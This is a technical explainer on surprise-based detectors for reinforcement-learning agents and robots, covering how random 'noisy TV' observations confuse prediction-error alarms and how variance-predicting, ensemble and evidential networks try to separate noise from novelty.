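# Telling unfamiliar states from random ones in surprise-based detectors

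## What surprise detectors measure and why randomness sets them off

A surprise detector is an alarm for a learning agent. It compares what the agent's model of the world predicted with what the sensors then reported, scores the difference, and fires when the score passes a threshold. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions, receive a numerical reward for the results, and come to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. The agent also trains a network on its own experience to predict what will happen next. When those predictions start to fail, a likely explanation is that the agent has entered a situation unlike anything in its training, where it would do better to stop or call for help than to carry on.

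Predictions also fail when the thing being predicted is random. Nobody can predict the next frame of television static or the next roll of a die, however many they have seen. A detector that measures only prediction error therefore gives these familiar things the same high score as something new. Exploration researchers have known about this defect since 1991 and now call it the noisy-TV problem. A "noisy TV" is any source of unpredictable observations that keeps the error high, whether it runs by itself or responds to the agent's actions.

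### Why an agent might need the alarm

What an agent learns often holds only in conditions like those of its training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes this problem in safety engineering. The makers of an autonomous system define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which they claim the system is safe, and those claims no longer apply once it leaves that range. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, can also occur inside the range. The paper gives the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's domain, while a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images is inside it, but the network may still fail to read it correctly. The second case is more awkward because the makers have promised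 that the car can handle it.

The reward can fail in the same way. Many systems use a reward model, a network trained to score behaviour, and its scores are reliable only for behaviour similar to its training examples. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) studied a setup in which a language model writes many candidate answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of candidates grew to 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that is unusual in a way the reward model overrates.

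To counter this, Yu and colleagues trained a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, and subtracted that network's error from each candidate's score. With 512 candidates, accuracy rose to 81.1% on GSM8K, the only dataset the second network had trained on, and to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Picking answers by low error alone, without the reward model, reached 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so part of the gain there probably reflects how bad the reward model was.

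They describe their method as curiosity in reverse, which fits the history. Prediction error entered machine learning as an intrinsic reward, which an agent gives itself for exploring. In many tasks the external reward is so rare that an agent acting at random never finds it. Rewarding the agent for bad predictions pushes it towards places it has not learned yet. A deployed system can use the same prediction error as a penalty, because in an unfamiliar state its policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) and its reward may both be wrong.

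Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, turned an exploration score into a signal for when a human expert should take over from an agent, for example in a car-racing game. The score, random network distillation (RND), measures how badly a trained network imitates a fixed random network on a given state. The agent drives until the score passes a threshold. The expert then drives until the score has stayed below the threshold for a set number of consecutive steps. They added this delay because, with the threshold alone, the expert kept being called back for very short spells. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies RND to robots, as a test for situations outside the training data. *DR-MPC* (2024), a system for steering a robot among people, measures familiarity by the distance to similar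 states in the robot's memory, but uses it in much the same way. The robot carries out its learned action if the state is familiar or if a hand-written check passes the action as safe. Otherwise, a fallback policy steers the robot towards free space.

Mistaking static for an unfamiliar state has different consequences when surprise is used to halt a robot rather than to guide exploration. An exploring agent loses training time while it lingers in front of static. If a robot keeps halting needlessly, its operators are likely to raise the threshold, and the detector may then miss states that are unfamiliar.

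### The score and the two kinds of uncertainty

The simplest score is the squared prediction error. If the model predicts f and the sensor reads y, the score is (y − f)². For an image, the score is the sum or average of the squared errors over all the pixels, or over features that a network extracts from them.

The other common score is surprisal: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. An event to which the model gave probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and the rarer the model took an event to be, the higher its surprisal. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, defined their exploration reward as surprisal and then computed squared error, which sounds like a switch but is not one. If the model's prediction is a bell curve centred on f with variance σ², then

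surprisal = (y − f)² / 2σ² + ½ log(2πσ²).

If σ is the same for every state, the second term is constant and the first is the squared error times a constant. Both scores then rank all observations identically, and any threshold on one corresponds to a threshold on the other. This equivalence fails only when the model predicts a separate σ for each state.

An alarm also needs a threshold, and two rates describe how well a given threshold works. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps on which the alarm fires, and the detection rate is the share of abnormal steps on which it does. Engineers often set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores collected during normal running. At the 95th percentile, the alarm fires on at most about one normal step in twenty.

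Ideally, the score would track epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data would reduce. But it also picks up aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and which more data would not reduce with the same model and sensors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), treat the two as relative to the model and its inputs. If the model gets more inputs, some of what looked like chance may become predictable, but there is also more to learn. Whether a die is random at all is debatable, but an agent whose sensors give no clue to the next face may as well treat it as random. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible, pointing to ignorance that no amount of data from the usual source would cure.

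A short calculation shows how both kinds end up in one number. Fix a state, and let m be the true average of the sensor's readings there. The prediction f depends on which data the model happened to train on, so let g be the average prediction over all the training sets it might have had. Then

y − f = (y − m) + (m − g) + (g − f).

Square both sides and take the average. The right-hand side gives three squares and three cross-products, and the cross-products vanish: y − m averages to zero and has nothing to do with the earlier training data, g − f averages to zero over training sets, and m − g is a fixed number. What is left is

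E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − m)²] + (m − g)² + E[(f − g)²],

where E stands for the average. The first term is the noise, the scatter of the readings around their own mean. The second is the squared bias, the amount by which the model is wrong on average over possible training sets. The third is the variance, the amount by which its predictions depend on the accident of which data it saw. The model f appears nowhere in the noise term, so no amount of training can touch it. Training works on the other two, and can bring both to zero if the network is flexible enough and the data keep coming.

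Suppose a model predicts each roll of a fair die by averaging all the rolls so far. The rolls have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.92. After N rolls, the model's prediction has no bias and a variance of 2.92/N, so its expected squared error on the next roll is 2.92 + 2.92/N. That is 5.83 after one roll, 3.21 after ten and 2.95 after a hundred, and it never goes below 2.92. The model learns nearly everything it can about the die in the first few dozen rolls, and the score hardly changes after that.

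Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, write out the same split for exploring agents. They conclude that an agent should look for places where the variance term is large, because it has something to learn there, but that it can observe only the total. In a small demonstration, a network receives an image of a handwritten digit and has to predict a second image. If the first is a 0, the second is the same image; if the first is a 1, the second is a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained on plain squared error could not reduce its error on the random pairs, so those pairs kept earning a much larger intrinsic reward than the fixed ones.

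Surprisal has a similar floor. Burda and colleagues note that even an agent with a perfect model of a random event has an average surprisal equal to the event's entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable its outcomes are. The entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 2.6 bits for a fair die. A screen of static with 10,000 pixels, each black or white at random, has 10,000 bits of entropy per frame, which partly explains why television became the standard example.

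Real errors don't divide cleanly into the three terms. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of high prediction error: too few similar examples, a random target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model available. Only the first is a sign of novelty. The last two can leave a permanent bias, and missing information behaves like noise because the same input keeps leading to different outcomes. A detector can therefore fire indefinitely on something with no randomness in it because the network is too small or the camera points the wrong way.

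### One sensor in four states

The smallest example that shows the problem has one sensor, a model that has finished learning, and four states the agent can be in.

| State | What the sensor reads | Model's prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 on average |
| Noisy | the face of a fair die: mean 3.5, variance 2.92 | 3.5 | 0.25, 2.25 or 6.25, a third of the time each |
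| Unseen | unknown: the agent has no data | whatever the network happens to output | could be anything |
| Changed | the quiet state after a fault: now 1 | 0 | 1 |

The quiet and noisy states are both normal, and the agent has visited each many times. A good alarm would stay silent in these states and fire in the other two.

Of the four states, the unseen one is the hardest to score because there is no data for it. Networks usually predict worse on inputs unlike their training data, so prediction error can be a sign of novelty, but a new state does not always produce a large error. If the network still predicts 0 in a new state where the sensor reads 0.2, the squared error is 0.04, which looks ordinary.

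The changed state gives a reading of 1, which is ten standard deviations from anything the quiet state normally produces and so is clearly a fault. Its squared error is 1, so the threshold must be just below 1 to catch it. At that level, four of the die's six faces (one, two, five and six) also set off the alarm. The detector therefore fires on two thirds of the rolls for as long as the agent stays near the die.

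Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also make the detector miss the changed state. Suppose a tenth of the normal steps are die rolls, the rest are quiet, and the engineer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of all the normal scores pooled together. Out of 1,000 normal steps, 900 are quiet and score close to zero. The 100 rolls divide about equally among scores of 0.25, 2.25 and 6.25. In ascending order, the first 900 scores are quiet ones and the next 33 or so are 0.25, so the 950th score, which sets the threshold, is 2.25. Only ones and sixes exceed it, and the false-alarm rate drops to about 3.3%, which is within the target. But the changed state scores only 1, so the detector no longer flags it.

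The noise therefore causes missed detections as well as false alarms, and the misses occur in a state with almost no noise. If the agent had never encountered the die, the alarm threshold would have been the 95th percentile of the quiet scores alone, about 0.04 (assuming normally distributed readings), and a reading of 0.2 would have been enough to trigger the alarm. With the die's scores in the pool, the quiet sensor's reading has to drift past 1.5 to trigger it.

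The results depend on how often the die is rolled. If rolls make up less than 5% of normal steps, the 95th percentile falls among the quiet scores, and the alarm catches the fault but also fires on practically every roll. Between 5% and 7.5%, the threshold is 0.25, and the alarm still catches the fault but fires on two thirds of the rolls. Above 7.5%, the threshold jumps to 2.25 and the alarm misses the fault. Above 15%, it jumps to 6.25, and the quiet sensor would have to read more than 2.5 to set off the alarm. An engineer who reports only the pooled false-alarm rate would not notice these changes, because that rate stays at or below 5% throughout.

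Averaging the score over several steps, a common way to steady an erratic alarm, makes the problem worse. The longer the agent stays in one state, the closer its average score comes to 0.01 if the state is quiet, 1 if it is changed and 2.92 if it is noisy. The changed state, which is the fault, therefore scores between two normal states. With a long enough average, any threshold low enough to detect the fault also sets off the alarm in the noisy state every time.

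### Curiosity and the television

The surprise score and its defect, a sensitivity to randomness, are about equally old. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that earns reward whenever its model of the world disagrees with reality; Schmidhuber (2010) dates the idea to 1990. The reward draws the controller towards situations that the model predicts badly, and visiting them supplies data that improves the model. As the errors shrink, so does the reward, and the controller becomes "bored" (Schmidhuber's word) and moves on to something that the model still gets wrong.

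All of this depends on the errors shrinking. In a second paper that year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) conceded that they may not shrink in a partly random environment. The controller will settle on the "inherently unpredictable" parts of its surroundings and keep collecting reward there, although the model cannot improve. He mentioned a similar problem with things that are predictable in principle but very hard to learn. He proposed rewarding learning progress, meaning the decrease in error, instead of the error itself.

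Learning progress proved hard to compute for large networks, and when interest in curiosity revived in the 2010s, researchers tried another solution. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, went back to rewarding raw prediction error but changed what the agent had to predict. In their example, an agent watching leaves move in a breeze will never predict where each leaf goes, and has no reason to try. They divided the things that can change an agent's observations into those the agent controls, those it does not control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver, and those it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves. The prediction task ought to cover only the first two.

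The method does this with inverse-dynamics features. One network turns each camera frame into a short list of numbers, called features. A second network takes the features of two successive frames and predicts which action the agent took between them. The two networks train together on that task alone, so nothing in the training rewards recording information that doesn't help identify the action, and the features should therefore omit the leaves. A forward model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, then works with these features instead of pixels, and its error becomes the intrinsic reward.

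Pathak and colleagues tested their method in a nine-room maze built in the video game Doom, where the only external reward came from reaching a distant goal. They replaced 40% of the agent's view with a fixed patch of white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels had managed the same task without the patch but did much worse with it. However, the agent's actions had no effect on the noise in this test, so there was no reason for the features to record it.

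A year later Burda and colleagues, a group that included Pathak, tried the other kind. They had just run curious agents without external reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and had seen no sign of the noisy-TV problem in the games. So they built a simulated maze where the problem ought to appear. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent another action, which switched the television to a random channel.

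They ran the experiment with inverse-dynamics features and with random features, which come from an untrained network. Learning slowed drastically with both, but some agents that ran long enough came to reach the goal consistently, presumably because they eventually stumbled on it and the external reward took over. The evidence is limited to one purpose-built maze and, by the paper's usual practice, three runs per curve. It is still fairly clean, because no agent had reached the goal without curiosity and the television was the only change.

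Random features unsurprisingly failed, since nothing trains a random network to leave out the television. The inverse-dynamics features failed because they are trained to identify the agent's actions, and once the agent has a button for the television, the picture on the screen is evidence about those actions. To distinguish "changed the channel" from "did nothing", the network must detect that the picture is different. It encodes each frame separately, so the features of each frame must contain enough of the picture to tell one channel from another. The next channel is still random, so the forward model can learn that the picture will change but not what it will change to, and its error stays high at every press of the button. Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe this as giving the agent a remote control. The same applies to the die, since features of this kind may well ignore it if it rolls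 by itself but cannot if the agent throws it.

Randomness can trap an agent even without a television. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, Burda and Edwards compare the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine and describe a more ordinary source of randomness. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often add "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the current one, to keep the agent from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of many connected rooms, this makes the passage from one room to the next unpredictable. Similarly, a robot with a worn gripper or a slow motor triggers noise whenever it acts.

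The television experiment exaggerates how often an alarm would encounter noise. A curious agent seeks high scores, so it keeps going back to the button, whereas a robot with a job to do would encounter the noise only when its work took it there. The score would be just as high each time, but there would be fewer encounters. The experiment also leaves out an alarm's other task, catching faults, where inverse-dynamics features have a weakness that matters less to an explorer. Burda and colleagues warn that such features may fail to represent important parts of the surroundings that the agent cannot immediately affect. In the four-state example, suppose that the quiet sensor is a thermometer that none of the agent's actions affect. Its reading doesn't help identify what the agent did, so the features need not include it, and when it jumps from 0 to 1 the prediction error in the features may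 not change at all.

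## Comparing the error with the noise the model expects

Inverse-dynamics features are meant to keep noise out of the model's predictions, but they may also leave out the thermometer. A more direct remedy is to let the model predict everything and judge each error against the size of error that is normal in that state. An error of 1 is routine for the die but unusually large for the quiet sensor, and a detector confuses the two only if it measures both on the same scale. On this view, surprise is the right signal, and the squared-error detector fails because its model predicts a value but not how widely the readings will scatter around it.

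Ordinary robots provide some support for the argument, because their prediction errors vary even when nothing has gone wrong. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learned model's errors typically rise late in a sequence and near points where the robot touches something. A detector with a single threshold can report this normal rise as a fault.

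### A network that predicts its own error

The usual tool is a network with two outputs for each quantity it predicts, a mean f and a variance σ². Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used such networks for tasks like estimating the distance to every point in a photograph. The training minimises

loss = (y − f)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²,

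which is the surprisal of a bell curve without its constant. Both outputs depend on the input, so the network can predict a small variance in one state and a large one in another.

The error term, (y − f)² / 2σ², pulls the predicted mean towards the readings. It also shrinks as the variance grows, so on its own it would drive the variance to infinity everywhere. The log term, ½ log σ², prevents this because it grows with the variance. Doubling σ² adds about 0.35 to the log term and halves the error term, so it lowers the total loss only where the squared errors are large compared with the variance already predicted.

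If f is fixed and the average squared error in some state is A, the average loss there is A/(2σ²) + ½ log σ². Its derivative with respect to σ² is −A/(2σ⁴) + 1/(2σ²), which is zero when σ² = A. The variance output therefore settles at the network's own average squared error in that state, without training labels for how noisy each state is. In practice the network outputs log σ², which keeps the variance positive and avoids dividing by zero.

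In Kendall and Gal's depth estimates, the predicted variance was largest for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another. Predicting this variance added almost nothing to the running time. Their method for estimating epistemic uncertainty runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off, which often made prediction 50 times slower. The difference in speed matters for an alarm that has to give a score at every step.

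### Dividing by the variance or subtracting it

After learning the quiet and noisy states, the network predicts a variance of 0.01 for the quiet state and 2.92 for the noisy one. A detector can then divide the error by the predicted standard deviation to get the standardised residual, or subtract the predicted variance from the squared error. The table shows the square of the standardised residual so that all three scores are comparable.

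| State | Squared error | Divided by the variance | Minus the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.01 on average | 1 on average | 0 on average |
| Noisy | 0.25, 2.25 or 6.25 | 0.09, 0.77 or 2.14 | −2.67, −0.67 or 3.33 |
| Unseen | could be anything | depends on a guessed variance | depends on a guessed variance |
| Changed | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |

After dividing by the expected noise, the changed state scores 100 and no die roll scores above 2.2, as predicted. With the earlier mix of 900 quiet steps and 100 rolls, the threshold at the 95th percentile of the divided scores is about 3.7. No die roll reaches it, and the quiet sensor now passes it with an error of 0.19 instead of 1.5.

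This makes the detector less sensitive in the noisy state. At that threshold, a reading in the noisy state triggers the alarm only if it is below 0.2 or above 6.8, so a seven would trigger it but a sensor stuck at three would not. A reading of 3.5, which no die can show, gets the lowest possible score because the bell curve peaks there. A network that output a separate probability for each face would catch the 3.5, but it would still miss the stuck sensor if it judged each reading on its own.

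Using surprisal with a learned variance only partly fixes the problem, because its log term is larger in a noisy state however well the model knows that state. With the same 1,000 steps, the 95th percentile of the surprisal equals the surprisal of a two or a five. Ones and sixes would still set off the alarm, while the quiet sensor would set it off only with a reading above 0.25.

Subtracting the expected noise makes a weaker alarm than dividing by it. Subtraction brings the average score to zero in every state the model has learned, which suits an exploring agent because it learns from the total of many rewards. But a single roll of one or six still scores 3.33, well above the fault's 0.99. Averaging over several steps helps here, although it made matters worse for the raw squared error. After sixty rolls the average score is typically within about 0.3 of zero, which is low enough to tell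 the rolls from the fault, but division can do this in one step.

Subtracting twice the variance correctly ranks the fault, which scores 0.98, above the die, which scores at most 0.42. This works only because a die has no rare, extreme outcomes. If the noise followed a bell curve with the same variance, about one reading in eight would still score higher than the fault.

### Aleatoric mapping agents and the television

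Aleatoric mapping agents, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in a 2021 preprint to solve the noisy TV problem, use subtraction. Their reward is the squared error minus η times the predicted variance, where η is a weight the researcher chooses. The idea came from a neuroscience theory that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals how uncertain a prediction is expected to be. In the handwritten-digit test that the plain network had failed, the new network learned to predict a high variance for the random pairs, and the reward for those pairs fell to the level of the fixed ones.

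*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports a fuller set of tests. One used small grid worlds of four or six rooms. An action called "done", which otherwise did nothing, filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. The researchers counted the different states each agent visited. An agent rewarded for plain squared error explored well without the noise and very little with it, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. In a comparison of settings, the aleatoric mapping agent visited 100 states without the noise and 92 with it.

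With a different value of one setting, though, the same agent visited 85 states without the television and 5 with it. The setting, λ, multiplies the log term in the loss. Repeating the earlier calculation gives σ² = A/λ, so at λ = 1 the predicted variance matches the average squared error, and at λ = 0.1 it is ten times too large. The agent that resisted the television used 0.1, and the one that got trapped used 1. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that the observations in these grid worlds are sparse, which makes the network reluctant to predict any variance, so the real overestimate may have been much less than tenfold. They also clipped negative rewards to zero to compensate for overestimates. (The counts come from an early version of the code, which recorded only one of 16 parallel copies of the agent.)

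An inflated variance does more harm in an alarm than in an explorer. If the quiet state's variance were overestimated tenfold, the changed state's standardised score would drop from 100 to 10, and smaller faults would look like normal readings.

The researchers then trained agents on curiosity alone in two video games, *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, adding a button that replaced the next frame with random photographs. With the button, the aleatoric mapping agent did better than every other method in the comparison. Without it, the agent roughly matched plain pixel prediction but did worse than random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features.

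The *Mario* results also suggest a trade-off, as an agent that discounts noise heavily plausibly also discounts some things it could have learned. With the settings of the main experiment, the agent's greatest distance was 616 without the television and 715 with it. Raising λ to 10, which shrinks the predicted variance and brings the score closer to plain squared error, gave the longest distance of any setting without the television (1,092) and the shortest with it (451). Each method had five runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

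The 2022 version also makes the broader claim that methods researchers had thought immune to the television fall into the trap. The preprint had already reported this for random network distillation in the games, and the 2022 version reports it in the grid worlds too. It also adds ensemble disagreement, which rewards an agent where several separately trained models give different predictions. That method withstood the television in the grid worlds but not in the games, and in *Mario* it did even worse when the television showed random pixels instead of photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suspect that these scores stop approximating epistemic uncertainty when the trap can show very many different images.

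The Atari game *Bank Heist* also contains a noisy TV that the experimenters did not add. A getaway car can leave a maze at the side of the screen and re-enter it, and each time the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics features kept leaving and re-entering, dropping dynamite whose explosions it also could not predict. Subtracting the predicted variance from its reward stopped this behavior, and the car covered more of the maze. But the trap had little effect on most of the other methods, so the game is better evidence that noisy TVs occur naturally than that agents must subtract the variance to escape them.

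### Sampling the possible next states

None of those experiments contains a fault, so they don't show whether a variance-predicting network can raise a useful alarm. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) built a detector for that purpose, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They train five networks, each on its own random resample of the agent's experience, to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number that describes the state.

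At each step, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all. It then measures the squared distance between the real next state and each sample, averaged over the numbers that make up the state, and uses the smallest of the 1,000 distances as the score. An outcome therefore passes if at least one network gave it a reasonably high probability. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and largest distance, but the smallest worked best in all their scenarios.

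In the running example, the detector has the same effect as dividing by the variance, although it never does so. If the five networks agree about the noisy state, their samples cover the range from 1 to 6 so densely that every roll is close to a sample, and the typical score is below 0.0001. In the quiet state, the most extreme of 1,000 samples is usually about 0.32 from zero, so the changed state's reading of 1 scores about 0.46. With unlimited samples, even a fault would eventually have a sample close to it, but Haider and colleagues saw no sign of this at 200 samples per network.

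They tested the detector on four simulated control tasks, with an agent that had already learned each one. At a random moment in each episode, they changed the mass of the body parts, scaled or shifted the agent's actions, added noise to the actions, or applied a constant force. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

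For severe changes, the detector's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.96. Its largest lead was on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where it reached 0.96 and the next best method reached 0.65. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it only tied with a method that looks up the most similar steps in the training data. For changes of about 1%, its AUC was near chance, between 0.47 and 0.58. Haider and colleagues argue that missing these changes is acceptable because they reduced the agent's reward by no more than 1%.

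A second experiment is more directly relevant to using the variance. It used the same five networks and changed only the method for converting their predictions into a score.

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the samples alone | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Probability density of the real outcome | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Probability of an outcome at least as extreme | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
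| Smallest distance to a sample | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The spread alone, which ignores what happened next, was no better than chance on two tasks. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal states. All three scores that compare the prediction with the outcome did much better, which is good evidence that the detector should keep using surprise. The sampling score did only slightly better than the other two on CartPole, where five numbers describe the state, but its advantage was larger on HalfCheetah, where 23 do. In many dimensions, ordinary draws from a bell curve lie far from its peak, so even normal outcomes get a very low density and small errors can change the ranking.

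The detector accounts only for the noise it was trained on. When Haider and colleagues added new random noise to the sensors in seven tasks, the AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 in each. Slow sensor drift was harder to detect, with an AUC as low as 0.57 on one task. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) later ranked the detector first of eight by average score in *OOD-RL-Bench*.

Setting the threshold was still difficult. The obvious choice, the highest score in normal running, worked tolerably on three of the four tasks. On HalfCheetah, it gave an F1 score of only 0.60, compared with 0.83 for a threshold at the average score. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty steps caught. HalfCheetah's episodes are much longer than those of the other tasks, so its normal data contained more extreme peaks, and a single peak can set the maximum too high.

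### When the predicted variance is wrong

A standardised residual is reliable only if the predicted variance is accurate, and training does not determine what variance the network predicts in an unseen state. Suppose the network predicts 0 in a new state where the sensor reads 2. If it carries over the quiet state's variance of 0.01, the score is 400. If it treats the new state as more like the noisy one, it may predict a variance of 2.92, and the score is then 1.4, which falls within the normal range.

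To see how predicted variance changes on unfamiliar pictures, Kendall and Gal trained a depth network on one set of photographs and tested it on indoor scenes from another. The average predicted variance was 0.485 on the familiar set and 0.461 on the indoor scenes, while their estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose from 2.78 to 4.87. They concluded that predicted noise cannot identify unfamiliar inputs. The result is more encouraging for a detector that also sees the outcome, because it will not discount a real error as noise if the predicted variance has not risen. But in their other task, labelling the objects in street scenes, the measure of aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled on indoor pictures, from 0.111 to 0.264. That measure was an entropy, not a variance, but the increase fits poorly with their general statement that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data.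 Mavor-Parker and colleagues also concede that the variance estimates may be unreliable far from the training data.

A second problem starts during training. The variance output settles at the average squared error, which includes the bias and variance of the model's predictions as well as the noise, so whatever the network has yet to learn counts as noise. If the sensor always reads 2 in some state and the network still predicts 0, the state has no randomness, but the variance that minimises the loss is 4. The score is then 1, the same as the average for a thoroughly familiar die.

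The high variance also slows the learning that would correct it. The error term pulls on the mean with a force of (y − f)/σ², which is 0.5 in this state when the variance is 4 and would be 200 if it were 0.01. Kendall and Gal count this weighting as an advantage because it limits the damage from wrong labels in the training data. They also noticed that networks with only one kind of uncertainty ranked pixels in much the same order whichever kind it was, and suggested that when one kind is missing, the other may compensate for it.

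Their depth results contain some evidence on the other side. Training on a quarter of the photographs raised the typical error from 3.87 to 5.76, but the predicted variance rose only from 0.485 to 0.506, so the predicted noise reflected very little of the extra ignorance. One likely reason is that the variance output is trained on errors from the training pictures, which a large network can fit closely even when it does badly on new ones. An alarm built on such a network would have the opposite fault, a variance that is too small, so it would fire on ordinary inputs.

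If the network can learn the state, more training eventually corrects the mean and lowers the variance. Otherwise, the error and the high variance both remain. This may improve an alarm, because it no longer fires indefinitely on a state the model will never predict well. The greater danger is continuing to train the model while the alarm is in use, as an aleatoric mapping agent does. The network would gradually learn the changed state's reading as normal, or its error as noise, and the score would fall from 100 towards 1 with the fault still present. Haider and colleagues avoid this by training their networks before deployment and keeping them fixed afterwards.

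## Deep evidential networks, which output both uncertainties at once

A network that predicts a variance combines noise in the data and uncertainty from gaps in its training into one number. Deep evidential networks output a separate number for each. They predict a distribution over possible bell curves for the next reading, rather than a single curve, and the spread of that distribution represents the uncertainty from gaps in training.

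The usual ways to measure ignorance, such as training several networks or running one network many times with random parts switched off, are slow. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) sought the same information from a single run, for robots and other systems where repeated runs are impractical. On a depth-estimation task, their network took 0.003 seconds per prediction. An ensemble of five networks took 0.010 seconds and had five times as many parameters, and 50 runs with parts switched off took 0.107 seconds. Unlike some earlier evidential methods, theirs can be trained without examples of unfamiliar inputs.

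Another advantage of this method for an alarm is that an agent can compute the ignorance score before it acts, because the score depends only on the network's input. Squared error and standardised residuals require the outcome as well.

### Four outputs instead of two

Amini and colleagues start from the same bell curve as a variance-predicting network, with mean μ and variance σ², but treat both as unknown. The network outputs four numbers that describe which values are plausible:

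- γ (gamma) is the best guess of the mean.
- ν (nu) sets how precisely the network knows the mean. For a given σ², the mean follows a bell curve around γ with variance σ²/ν.
- α (alpha) and β (beta) describe the plausible values of σ². A larger β means more noise, and a larger α means more certainty about how much noise there is.

Statisticians call the result a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Its parameters have a convenient reading as counts of imaginary observations. The average of ν readings with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/ν, so ν = 20 amounts to knowing the mean as well as if one had averaged 20 readings. The two uncertainties follow directly:

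aleatoric uncertainty = β / (α − 1)

epistemic uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

The aleatoric uncertainty is the expected value of σ², and the epistemic uncertainty is the variance of μ. The epistemic uncertainty therefore always equals the aleatoric uncertainty divided by ν.

If this worked perfectly, the detector could tell the die from an unfamiliar state. After N rolls, the ideal network would output an aleatoric uncertainty of 2.92, the variance of a roll, and a ν of N. After 100 rolls, its epistemic uncertainty would be 0.03 and still falling. In an unseen state, ν should be close to zero and the epistemic uncertainty large.

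Even then, the score would not reflect the changed state. The network computes its score before the quiet sensor jumps to 1, from the same familiar input as always. The score can rise only if the odd reading becomes part of the next input. An evidential alarm therefore still needs to compare predictions with outcomes to catch such faults at once.

### How the network learns the four numbers

The training data contain readings but no labels for ν, α or β, so Amini and colleagues average over all the bell curves that the four outputs allow. This gives a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Its centre is γ, its squared width is β(1 + ν)/(να), and its 2α degrees of freedom set how heavy the tails are. The first part of the loss is the surprisal of the actual reading under this distribution.

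The second part penalises evidence for wrong predictions:

penalty = λ |y − γ| (2ν + α),

where λ is a weight that the researcher chooses and 2ν + α is the "total evidence". High evidence costs little where the predictions are accurate and a lot where they are poor.

The epistemic uncertainty depends strongly on λ. In one test, Amini and colleagues trained the network to learn y = x³ from noisy points with x between −4 and 4. As they reduced λ, the epistemic uncertainty outside that range shrank towards zero, but an alarm needs it to be high there. Increasing λ inflated it. They chose 0.01 for this problem and 0.1 for depth estimation, and they name the tuning of λ as one of the method's main limitations.

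On nine standard regression datasets, the evidential network still matched or beat both rival methods on the average surprisal of new data and ran roughly three to four times as fast, but its typical error was sometimes a little larger. Amini and colleagues also trained the network to estimate depth in indoor scenes, then tested it on photographs of outdoor driving. Its uncertainty rose clearly, about as much as that of the slower methods. This is a fairly easy test of novelty, though, because bedrooms and roads look very different. In a reply to their reviewers, they conceded that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

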